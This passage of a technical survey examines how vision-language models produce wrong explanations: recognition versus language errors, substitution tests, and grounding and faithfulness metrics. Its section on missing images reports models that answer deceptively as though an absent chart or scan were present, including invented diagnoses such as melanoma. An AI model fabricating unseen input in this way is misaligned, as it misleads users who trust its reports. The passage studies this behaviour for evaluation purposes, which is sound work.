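The object-detector experiment suggests that access to the image is not enough. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which visual information goes unused. They first solved visual tasks directly from the features produced by image encoders. For example, to find the same point in two photographs, they picked the candidate with the most similar features. They then connected each encoder, unchanged, to a language model and asked it the same questions in words, once with the image and once with a blank one.

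These are the results, in percent correct, for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone:

| Task | Encoder read directly | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in two views of a scene (four options) | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Find the matching part of a similar object (four options) | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Decide which of two objects is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
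| Decide which of two pictures matches a style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |

On the two matching tasks, the whole model did worse with the image than without it, and no better than guessing. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the researchers trained an extra network to read depth from the encoder. However, the gap was largest on the matching tasks, which needed no such training.

Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations. They first checked whether the information fades on its way through the model, and found that they could still read most of it from the later layers, apart from a sharp drop in the last layer on some tasks. They next tested whether the wording of the question was at fault, but an optimised prompt helped only a little. Finally, they separately fine-tuned the image encoder, the connecting layer and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same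 number of trainable weights each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, which suggests that the main bottleneck is how the language model uses the information.

An older study, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), supports this. Simple classifiers could solve two basic geometric tasks from the encoder's features with at least 99.47% accuracy, although vision-language models struggled with tasks of this kind. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved the accuracy of several model families without training by highlighting the image regions that the models' own deep layers had already marked as relevant.

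But *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that when researchers impaired the processing of visual features in three models, the language decoder could largely make up for it. Whether the decoder can compensate may depend on the type of information. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models use visual detail much better when they can name what the image shows, because they can then solve the problem through language. This may be harmless when the name is right, but if a model that relies on names calls a swallow a "painted bunting", it could easily overlook the brown wing.

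#### A disagreement inside the model

None of these studies shows that a model has information against a particular wrong answer while writing it. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its six models received a description of an object in a photograph and had to write the coordinates of a box around it. Sometimes a model boxed the wrong object, which resembles a wrong class in that the model confidently picks out the wrong thing.

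The method works in three steps:

1. Record the model's internal state just before it writes the first coordinate.
2. Use a simple linear formula to predict a box from that state. The researchers fit this formula to boxes that the same model wrote for other images, so they don't need to know which boxes were right.
3. Compare the predicted box r with the written box b.

The disagreement, or *self-prediction residual*, is

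u = 1 − IoU(r, b)

where IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap, so a large u means that the model wrote a box far from the one its earlier state suggested.

The researchers used the residual to choose which fifth of the answers a person should review. A random fifth would contain 20% of the wrong-object errors, and a fifth chosen using the model's own probabilities for the coordinates contained 30.9%. Choosing with a probe, a small predictor that reads the internal states, raised the share to 50.5%, and adding the residual to the probe raised it to 60.7%. Across errors of all kinds, though, adding the residual raised the share only from 51.8% to 52.4%, so it mostly changed which errors the reviewer would find.

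On wrong-object errors, the predicted box tended to lie partway towards the right object. This is only modest evidence that the model had located the right object and then written something else. In the three models for which Cui and colleagues report it, the box predicted from the earlier state was right only 39 to 47% of the time, compared with 85 to 88% for the written box. Much of the signal also reflects how difficult an image is. When the researchers compared two models on the same image, one right and one wrong, the residual identified the wrong one in 60.8% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

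Ahmed and colleagues found a stronger internal signal for unsuitable images. They used a probe on the internal states of the released Qwen model to decide when to withhold an answer. This reduced unsupported answers from 44.7% to 5.4%, but it also withheld answers for 38.2% of the correct images. The model's internal states therefore contain information about a mismatch that its text usually leaves out, but not enough to separate good inputs from bad ones cleanly.

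### How well models find a planted error

A model may also fail to report an error because it cannot recognise one. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,997 chains of reasoning about images, each containing exactly one mistake. GPT-5 inserted the mistakes, and the rest of each chain had to stay coherent. Twenty experts checked an initial 10,000 chains in three rounds, and further screening left the final set. The mistakes fall into four types: misusing knowledge (44% of the chains), misreading the image (32%), misunderstanding the question (12%) and faulty logic (12%).

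In the easier version of the test, the model is told that the chain contains a mistake and has to name its type. In the harder version, it must first choose between "No Error" and "Error Present", then name the type of error if there is one. It gets credit only if both answers are right.

| Model | Told that there is an error | Must detect the error first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.65% | 61.39% |
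| GPT-5.2 | 64.30% | 58.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.04% | 55.18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.19% | 51.63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 59.29% | 50.43% |

Random choice scored 23.45% on the easier version, and human experts scored between 76% and 90%. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The second column counts an error only if the model both detects it and names its type correctly, so it can understate detection. If Gemini was equally good at naming the errors it detected and those it missed, it detected about 61.39 / 66.65 = 92% of the errors. The real rate could be much lower if it mostly missed errors that it could not have named either. Still, the small drop between the columns suggests naming the type is a large part of the difficulty.

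All the chains contain an error, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. A model that always chose "Error Present" would not be penalized, but in use it would attach a warning to every explanation.

Shi and colleagues also gave the models the original questions without the faulty reasoning. Models answered more accurately on the items where they had named the error correctly, as one would expect if checking an explanation takes the same understanding as producing it. A self-rationalising model may therefore struggle to find a misreading, because it would have to use the same visual abilities that led to it.

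However, poor detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify most of their own snowballed claims as false when researchers asked about them separately, and the models in *Tools Fail* were often better at rejecting a wrong result than at keeping it out of their answers. These models found the errors when asked to check for them, but a user who asks why a bird is a painted bunting isn't asking the system to check the classification.

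### Answering when there is no image

Removing the image tests a model's tendency to answer separately from its ability to perceive. Reporting that there is no picture requires no visual skill, so if the model describes one anyway, the cause must be something other than poor perception.

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measured how often a model responded deceptively, for instance by answering as though it had the chart. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, did so 87% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time. In a test with broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content missing, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

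Training seems able to remove most of this habit, but a broader test was less encouraging. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and gave the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when they were given extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in evaluations. Some newer models did worse than their predecessors.

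The two tests used different questions and different definitions of failure, so their figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that training a model to report missing input in some situations does not guarantee that it will do so in others. Similarly, training Qwen on black images did not improve how it handled wrong images.

The invented details can be harmful. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from medical images that did not exist, the model often named serious conditions, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A user who didn't notice that an upload had failed could mistake such an answer for a real finding.

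Instructions strongly affect how often a model answers questions that the image does not support. When Ahmed and colleagues told the released Qwen model to answer directly, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. When they told it to abstain if the image did not support the question, the rate fell to 7.0%, but the model also declined to answer for 38.0% of the correct images. It could report a mismatch when prompted, though not very selectively. Many explanation prompts discourage such reports, because "explain why this is a painted bunting" already assumes that it is one.

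Asadi and colleagues also found that models scored markedly lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when left to assume that there was an image. They take this as a sign that the models use a different, more cautious way of answering once the prompt has mentioned the problem. A missing image is still easier to report than a wrong class, since a swallow and a bunting are both small birds that differ in the details.

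### Which causes joint training removes

Joint training can remove one of these causes, the missing information, if it connects the text generator to the image. The benefit comes from this connection, so a cascade whose generator also receives the image has it too, and a jointly trained system that passes on only a label-like summary may not.

Joint training can also help the language component use visual information it would otherwise neglect, because it adjusts that component, where Fu and colleagues saw the largest gains. This depends on training examples whose answers require visual detail. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen's language model on correct images only, its accuracy on them rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its rate of unsupported answers on bad inputs also rose sharply, to 96.4%, when it should have reported that the task made no sense.

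Sharing weights does not remove the other causes. It adds no examples of a label that does not fit, and it does not reward admitting a mismatch. It also provides no independent check, since the explanation then depends on the same visual features as the mistaken class. Asadi and colleagues call the invention of missing images a side-effect of joint image-text training, but they did not compare their models with separately trained systems, so their results cannot show that joint training is the cause.

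Another experiment by Ahmed and colleagues separates the effect of better visual features from that of better training examples. They first trained only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that each question matched its correct image more closely than the wrong ones. This raised Qwen's unsupported answers on the held-out test from 45.0% to 72.6%. They then froze that layer and trained small additions to the language model on examples of all four kinds, which lowered the rate to an average of 9.4% over four training runs. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the model learned to report mismatches without changing how the encoder processed the pixels.

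## Tracing a wrong explanation to the stage that caused it

When a system gives a wrong explanation, its engineers need to know whether to repair the recogniser or the text generator. They can't determine this by counting the wrong explanations that accompany a wrong class, because some of those explanations would have been wrong even with the right class.

### The substitution test

The *substitution test* is a class swap test that keeps the image fixed, replaces the predicted class ŷ with the true class y, and generates the explanation again. If the error disappears, it depended on the wrong class.

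Suppose a system explains 1,000 images and misclassifies 160 of them. These invented figures show how many explanations are wrong before and after the substitution:

| | Images | Wrong with the predicted class | Wrong with the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class wrong | 160 | 136 | 32 |
| Class right | 840 | 84 | 84 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 116 |

The wrong class accounts for 104 of the 220 wrong explanations, or 47%, because these become correct when the generator receives the true class. Another 32 also follow a wrong class but stay wrong when the generator receives the true one, so counting all 136 would overstate the share at 62%. A perfect recogniser would still leave 116 wrong explanations.

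The 32 remaining errors make up 20% of the misclassified images, while only 10% of the correctly classified images have a wrong explanation. The images that are hard to classify in this example are probably also hard to describe.

In general, let w(x, c) be 1 if the explanation for image x and class c is wrong, and 0 if it is right. The share of errors due to the upstream class is

Σ [ w(x, ŷ) − w(x, y) ] / Σ w(x, ŷ) = (220 − 116) / 220 = 47%

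Correctly classified images add nothing to the top line, because ŷ and y are the same. The formula also subtracts any new errors. In the example, 24 misclassified images already had a correct explanation, and the table assumes that all 24 stay correct with the true class.

Graders should compare each explanation's claims with the image and ignore the class name. Otherwise, every explanation that now says "cliff swallow" would look better than one that says "painted bunting", even if both describe a red belly.

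An error can also disappear by chance when the generator runs again. In the earlier odds example, a generator with the wrong label wrote "red" 69% of the time, so a second run with the same label would omit it 31% of the time. Engineers can avoid this by always taking the most probable word, or they can rerun the generator with the wrong label as a control and subtract the errors that disappear anyway.

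Even with careful tests, the shares of errors traced to the two stages in separate tests can add up to more than 100%, because fixing either stage can prevent the same error. In the odds example, either the right label or stronger evidence from the image would usually have prevented the error. If the image opposed "red" by 36 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the odds of "red" would fall from 9/4 to 9/36, a probability of 20%.

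### Substitution in a single model

In a cascade, engineers can replace the class passed between the stages, as Fan and colleagues did with their X-ray findings. A self-rationalising model has no point between stages where they can do this. If it gives its answer before its explanation, an engineer can start its reply with "cliff swallow because" and let it continue, but this changes only the text. The internal features that led the model to "painted bunting" still influence every word that follows.

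Suppose the shared image encoder encoded a shadow as a red belly. The model might then generate "cliff swallow because it has a red belly". The substitution test would correctly count this as an error that the class did not cause, but that does not show that recognition was sound, because the same encoding error could have produced both the wrong class and the wrong explanation. A cascade has this problem too if its generator uses the recogniser's image features, but jointly trained models are usually designed to share these features.

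If the model writes its explanation before naming a class, the engineer has no class to replace when the explanation begins. The engineer can put the true class in the question instead, but "why is this a cliff swallow?" is a different task from "what is this, and why?" If a joint model passes on leaky attribute scores, replacing them with correct values can make its output worse, as Koh and colleagues found with knee X-rays, so an error that appears after the substitution may come from the unfamiliar input.

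### False objects in captions

An older method compares each error with the predictions of two simpler models, one that has only the image and one that has only the text. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, used it on systems that describe a photograph in one sentence. They first needed a way to count objects that a caption mentions but the photograph does not contain. Their measure, CHAIR, has two versions:

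- CHAIRᵢ = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one false object / all captions

One caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. It mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), but the image contains no bench, so CHAIRᵢ for that caption is 1/3.

The measure covers 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. A program maps synonyms such as "player" to the right category and checks each object against both the objects that annotators outlined and those that people mentioned in their captions. Both sources are necessary because annotators outlined only dining tables, for example, while people also write "table" for a coffee table, and because people's captions leave out many visible objects.

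On the standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, depending on the model. The CHAIR metric would not detect the swallow's red belly, because it checks objects but not their colours.

To look for causes, Rohrbach and colleagues calculated two scores for the objects in the captions:

- Image consistency is P(w | x), the probability that an image classifier gives to the object word w. The classifier uses the same visual features as the captioning model but does not receive the caption.
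- Language consistency is 1/R(w), where R(w) is the word's rank in the predictions of a language model that has only the preceding words. The most likely word scores 1 and the tenth most likely scores 0.1.

In one example, a caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the photograph showed no fork. The image classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model ranked "fork" first. The error therefore matches the language model's prediction better than the classifier's.

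The researchers then removed parts of one captioning model step by step, which raised the share of false objects from 7.5% to as much as 18.2%. Mistakes tended to agree with the image classifier in versions with few false objects, and with the language model in versions with many. During training, one version's mistakes also shifted from those typical of the language model to those typical of the image classifier. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that models learn to write fluently before they learn to use the image.

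Agreement is weaker evidence than a substitution because an image classifier trained on these photographs can also learn that forks go with plates of food. A falsely reported fork could therefore score highly on both measures. One score is a probability and the other depends on a rank, so they are more useful for comparing models than for identifying the cause of a particular error.

In the same paper, the researchers also intervened directly by blocking every word for an object that was not in the photograph and generating the captions again. Each new caption matched the original until the first false object, after which the words differed 47.3% of the time. One false object sometimes led to another, such as a false dog followed by a false frisbee. This is an early measurement of snowballing within a sentence, but a different word is not necessarily wrong, and replacing a correct object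 would also change later words.

### Failing to see and failing to know

A vision-language model can recognise an animal and still get facts about it wrong. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (July 2026), Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues sorted such errors with a series of tests on four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Their questions ask for a fact about something in a photograph, such as where an insect is native to. They removed every question that any of the models could answer with a white canvas in place of the photograph, which left 2,116 questions about plants and animals and 4,863 about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

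The tests follow a fixed order:

1. Ask whether the image shows the true entity, then ask the same about three wrong ones of a similar kind. The model passes if it says yes to the true name and no to all three others. Random yes-or-no answers would pass one time in 16.
2. If it passes, ask the original question.
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the entity's name in the question.

In one example, a model was shown Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang. It rejected that name, called the complex the Forbidden City, and placed it in Beijing. The Forbidden City is in Beijing, so the wrong location was consistent with the wrong class. In another example, a model agreed that an insect was a pale tussock moth but said it was native to the East Coast of North America, when the species lives in Europe and Asia.

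The shares below are percentages of all questions, and the ranges cover the four models.

| Outcome | Test result | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Fails the recognition check | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | Recognises the entity but is right only when the question names it | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | Recognises the entity but is wrong even when the question names it | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

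The best model answered only 20.8% of the plant and animal questions correctly, and the best score on the other set was 34.9%. Most errors came after the model had passed the recognition check, so a better recogniser alone would not have prevented them.

Naming the entity in the question works like a substitution test inside a single model, because it supplies the true class while the image stays the same. Doing so corrected the answers in the "unrecallable fact" row. Vo and colleagues take these as cases where the model recognised the entity but could not retrieve the fact from the image. Some may be recognition errors, however, because agreeing that a moth is a pale tussock is easier than naming it unprompted. A model could pass the recognition check and still answer the original question as if the moth were an American relative. The researchers acknowledge that a model that passes may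 still represent the entity too coarsely for the question, and they describe their categories as operational, not causal.

#### Predicting the type of error

Vo and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the type of error from the model's internal state before the model writes anything. They trained a small probe for each decision. Some probes used the state at the last part of the image input, and others used the state over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

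For this experiment, the researchers added another type of error, *visual-evidence failure*. They took images of entities that a model had recognised and blurred, compressed and otherwise degraded them until the model no longer recognised the entities. A probe then had to distinguish these images from images of entities the model had never recognised.

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. Random guessing gets a different score for each decision, depending on how common each outcome is, so the last column gives the best probe's gain over random guessing as a share of the largest possible gain.

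| Decision | Best probe reads | Score | Random | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the entity? | Image | 86.7 | 74.5 | 48% |
| Is the image degraded or the entity unknown? | Image | 97.0 | 31.4 | 96% |
| Will the answer be right after recognition? | End of prompt | 62.7 | 29.6 | 47% |
| Is the fact unknown or only unrecallable? | End of prompt | 53.5 | 49.8 | 7% |

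The 97.0 is for detecting artificial blur and noise, which is probably easy. Natural problems, such as an odd viewpoint or a hidden wing, may be harder to detect. The probe was weakest at distinguishing facts the model lacked from facts it could not retrieve, which it could barely do.

The third decision is the most useful for catching wrong answers. The model's state before the first word was a better guide than the probability the model gave to its finished answer, which scored 30.0, almost the same as random guessing. The state was also a better guide than the best method that used the finished answer, which scored 56.2. Once the model has begun to write a wrong answer, that answer can be just as probable as a right one.

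Finally, the researchers used the predicted error type to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image or naming the entity, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Much of this gain came from GPT-5 supplying facts that the smaller models lacked, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the predicted causes were right.

### How many errors begin in perception

Recent benchmark studies attribute most failures to perception, but the share depends on the questions and on who classifies the errors. For example, the 55% that Tian and colleagues attributed to perception covers only one model, Vision-R1, and GPT-5 classified its mistakes.

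The largest sample of failures is in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of 522 questions about what a photograph or video implies, such as whether a car would fit into a gap. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Claude Opus 5 assigned one main cause to each of 8,573 failures by 24 models. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to "latent inference" (missing or misreading something the scene only implies) and 5% to reasoning.

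Perception's share of the failures depends heavily on the boundary between perception and latent inference. Missing the decisive visual cue was the most common single cause, at 21%, and Guo and colleagues count it as latent inference. If it counted as perception, perception's share would rise from 53% to about 74%. The share also depends on the mix of images and videos, since perception caused 66% of the failures on images but a minority of those on videos.

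Claude Opus 5 made these judgements from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. One question asked whether the chains between some horses and a plough were bearing its weight. GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, answered no because the chains hung in slack curves, but the reference answer described them as straight and rigid. The explanation is wrong but consistent with the answer, and we cannot determine from the text alone how it arose. The model may have misread the chains and drawn a valid conclusion, or it may have chosen "no" first and then described the chains to match. Asking it separately whether the chains were straight or curved would help to distinguish these two causes.

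Guo and colleagues provide better evidence by running four models as agents that could crop the images and zoom in. On the same tasks, failures fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110 and misidentified objects or people from 181 to 147. But cases where a model mistook overlap in the flat image for alignment in depth hardly changed, from 102 to 101. Zooming in can recover a small detail but adds little information about depth. The agents also reasoned more, in some cases over ten times as much, so cropping and zooming may not explain the whole improvement.

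*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the highest share, placing 73% of the wrong answers by 18 models in visual perception. Its 544 prompts set tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs with no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues designed each prompt to test a single skill and categorized the prompts beforehand, so the 73% appears to reflect which questions the models failed, not a diagnosis of each answer. This avoids guessing at causes from the text, but a benchmark with more counting questions and fewer word puzzles would produce a higher figure. The pooled total also gives more weight to weaker models, because they make more mistakes.

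*TuringSpace* (2026) classified failures more carefully, but on a smaller sample. It gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon interactive spatial puzzles and attributed 57.1% of their 380 failures to perception. An AI judge examined the screenshots as well as the text, and one of the researchers then relabelled every failure, agreeing with the judge 90.3% of the time. Misjudged depth was again a major cause, with 152 failures. In tasks where the models could see the effects of their actions, perception errors still caused 48 of 63 failures, so new visual evidence did not reliably correct a misreading.

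These percentages describe the remaining failures, which may be few. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure of consistency over repeated attempts and close variants of a prompt. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score on that measure, 92.4%.

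Strong models still fail many harder visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also from November, has 2,876 questions that three people each answered correctly from the image. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of eight models, solving 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three attempts, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max at 63.9%. Its score on counting questions was 27.5%, also the highest of the eight. The test did not include GPT-6.2 Astra. The benchmark excludes questions that models found easy, so the scores are not everyday error rates.

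Su and colleagues warn that their checks do not isolate perception as the cause of a wrong answer. In one of their examples, a speech bubble contained the nonsense word "cirto", but GPT-6 Astra read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts, and three other models made the same mistake. A benchmark that sorts errors by skill would count this as a perception error because the task is to read text. The comparison that Rohrbach and colleagues used would probably attribute it to language, because "Grito" is the word one would expect in such a bubble. If the image encoder captured the letters correctly and the language model overrode them, a better encoder would not fix the error.

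## Measuring whether an explanation fits the image and the model's decision

The easiest way to detect a wrong explanation is to check whether it agrees with the predicted class, because a program can do this from the text alone. However, this check misses wrong explanations that agree with a wrong predicted class.

### Why agreement with the class is weak evidence

Suppose a system classifies 84% of images correctly, as the bird classifier of Hendricks and colleagues did. Its explanations agree with the predicted class for 95% of the right predictions and 92% of the wrong ones (both figures are invented). If an explanation agrees with its class, the probability that the class is right is

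(0.84 × 0.95) / (0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.92) = 0.844

Agreement between an explanation and its class raises our confidence only from 84% to 84.4%. Disagreement is more informative because it lowers our confidence to 76.6%, but only about one explanation in 18 disagrees with its class.

When an explanation passes a check, the odds that the class is right are multiplied by the pass rate for right predictions divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. Here that ratio is 0.95 / 0.92 = 1.03, so the check is nearly useless. If 90% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones passed, the ratio would be 2.25, and a pass would raise the probability that the class is right from 84% to 92%.

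A model can become more consistent while getting worse at its task. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 vision-language models pairs of photographs that differed in one edited object, and asked in separate questions whether the two pictures were the same and whether they were different. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself. InternVL2.5-8B did so for 32.5% of the easy pairs and only 12.5% of the hard ones, but it also wrongly called more of the hard pairs the same (98.4%, compared with 86.5% of the easy pairs). GPT-4o contradicted itself more often on the hard pairs (22.8%) than on the easy ones (5.0%).

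Comparing the explanation with the class is less useful than comparing it with the image, which tests whether it is grounded, or with the process that produced the class, which tests whether it is faithful to the model.

### Checking details against the image

CHAIR, the 2018 measure of false objects in captions, covers only a fixed list of objects. He and colleagues developed a score called *Visual Fidelity* that can cover any visual detail. It takes three steps:

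1. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, worded so that "yes" confirms a detail.
2. A vision-language model, the verifier, answers each question from the image.
3. The score is the share of questions with the answer "yes".

For the swallow labelled "painted bunting", the questions might be whether the bird is small, whether its belly is red and whether its head is blue. Only the first answer is "yes", so Visual Fidelity is 1/3.

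A perfect score does not mean that the explanation supports the class. The flycatcher rationale that Kumar and colleagues describe could score 1 without distinguishing the two species. He and colleagues therefore added a second score, *Contrastiveness*, which measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. A program first hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation. A language model then turns each possible answer j into a statement, and another model estimates the probability pⱼ that the explanation supports it. If ŷ is the predicted answer, the score is

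Contrastiveness = p_ŷ / Σⱼ pⱼ

In the example where a model mistook afternoon for noon, the explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also supported "afternoon" with 0.72. This lowered its Contrastiveness to 0.57.

The formula does not include the image. A red belly and a blue head fit few birds other than a painted bunting, so the sentence about the swallow would score close to 1. The training reward in the original bird system had the same weakness. Multiplying the two scores helps, because an explanation then needs details that are both true and distinctive to score well.

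He and colleagues tested the scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets. A-OKVQA has common-sense questions about photographs, VizWiz has questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs, and MMMU-Pro has hard questions from many academic subjects. LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o generated the answers and explanations. The table shows the average score for right answers minus the average score for wrong ones, so a larger number means the score better separates right answers from wrong ones.

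| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the predicted answer | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Agreement with common sense | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Visual Fidelity × Contrastiveness | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |

The measure in the top row is a graded version of the agreement check, and it partly separates right answers from wrong ones. Visual Fidelity alone is hardly better on average and is worse on two of the three datasets. Most of the improvement comes from combining it with Contrastiveness. How sensible an explanation sounds barely predicts whether the answer is right.

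A model's own confidence is sometimes just as useful. On A-OKVQA, the probability that LLaVA gave to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones by 0.252, less than the 0.320 for the product of the two scores. But the probability was better calibrated, meaning that it was closer to the actual share of right answers, with an average error of 0.046 against 0.164. On the harder MMMU-Pro questions, the product was better calibrated, with an average error of 0.144 against 0.356 for LLaVA's confidence.

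The poor results on VizWiz have two likely causes. Some answers marked wrong were valid, and some wrong answers came with well-grounded explanations. For example, GPT-4o correctly read the title "set up windows" in a photograph, but the reference answers included "windows 7 home premium". An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong answers whose explanations had a Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and accepted 12 of them. For LLaVA, the expert accepted only 3 of 20, so many of its well-grounded explanations did accompany a wrong answer.

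VizWiz questions also have no list of possible answers, so GPT-4o had to write the alternatives that Contrastiveness needs. It was given the correct answer to do this, which nobody would have when using the system. Replacing the original options in A-OKVQA with generated ones reduced how well Contrastiveness separated right and wrong answers by about 0.13.

### Misread details in a chain of reasoning

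Long chains of reasoning contain many sentences that are not about the image at all. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, therefore score only the sentences that describe it. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes its own description of the image. It then splits the chain into steps, labels each one as perception or reasoning, and decides whether each perception step is true of the image. The result is the *Unfaithful Perception Rate*:

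UPR = untrue perception steps / all perception steps

"Unfaithful" here means ungrounded. These are the results for four models with 7 billion parameters on MMVP, a set of 300 questions that test perception:

| Model | Right answers | UPR |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| Ocean-R1 | 41.3% | 8.2% |
| OpenVLThinker | 50.7% | 11.8% |

The most accurate model had the highest share of untrue descriptions, and the least accurate had the lowest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the table shows that a model with a low UPR can still answer poorly. UPR also depends on the questions. For ThinkLite-VL, it was 13.4% on another benchmark, MMEvalPro, and 22.0% on HallusionBench.

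The rates look low for models that gave so many wrong answers. One reason is that a model can read the details correctly and still reason badly about them. Another is that the UPR counts every perception step equally. Suppose a chain about the swallow contains nine true sentences about its wings, its perch and the sky, and one false sentence about a red belly. Its UPR is 10%, even though the false sentence decides the class. Adding ten true but irrelevant sentences would halve the rate without improving the explanation.

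### Naming the differences between two pictures

In another part of their benchmark, Lv and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of photographs that differed by two to five edits, in which an object changed colour, disappeared or moved. They first asked a model how many differences there were, then repeated its answer as fact and asked it to find them. If a model said four when there were two, it had to correct itself or invent two more, so a wrong number affects the description much as a wrong class affects an explanation.

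*Difference Reasoning Faithfulness* (DRF) is the share of the differences a model describes that match a real one, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the scores for five of the models, all out of 100:

| Model | Detecting that the pictures differ | DRF |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.1 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.0 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.8 | 29.5 |

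GLM-4.5V had the highest DRF of the 12 models, yet about 42% of the differences it described did not match a real one. Lv and colleagues call the gap between the two columns "Seeing but Lying". That name overstates what the gap shows, because detecting some difference is much easier than describing each one correctly. Every pair in this part of the benchmark differs, so a model that always answered "different" would score 100 in the first column even if it ignored the images.

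Despite its name, DRF measures whether claims fit the images, not whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. It also doesn't penalise omissions, so a model that correctly described only one difference out of five would score 100.

### Editing what the explanation cites

An explanation could pass all the checks above and still be unrelated to how the model chose its answer. To test for this, researchers change something the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes.

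Ding and colleagues do this with edited images. They ask a model for an answer and an explanation, and a language model picks out a visual detail that the explanation presents as a cause. An image editor alters only that detail, turning a yellow light green, for instance, and the model answers and explains again. A judge model then gives two marks, each 0 or 1:

- Prediction change: is the new answer consistent with the edit?
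- Concept consistency: does the new explanation reflect the edit?

The *Counterfactual Consistency Score* multiplies the two marks for each detail and averages the results over all the details. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 0.559 and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B 0.435. Taken at face value, these scores mean that even the best model's explanations failed about a third of the time.

An explanation can fail this test without misrepresenting the decision. If a red belly and a blue head were each enough for the class "painted bunting", changing only the belly would not change the class, even though the explanation named two real causes. A judge that required a new answer would mark the explanation as inconsistent.

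The method also assumes that the cited detail is in the image, but in a consistent wrong explanation it often isn't. For example, if the explanation cites a red belly and the bird's belly is white, an editor has no red belly to recolour.

### Comparing which inputs matter

Parcalabescu and Frank avoid this problem by comparing how strongly each part of the input affects the answer with how strongly it affects the explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, uses *Shapley values*, a game theory method for dividing a result fairly among the players who contributed to it. Here the players are the words of the prompt and small patches of the image. Removing them in many combinations shows how much each one raises or lowers the probability of a word the model writes.

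Let φⱼᵗ be the Shapley value of input j for output word t. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Scale the values for each output word: rⱼᵗ = φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ|
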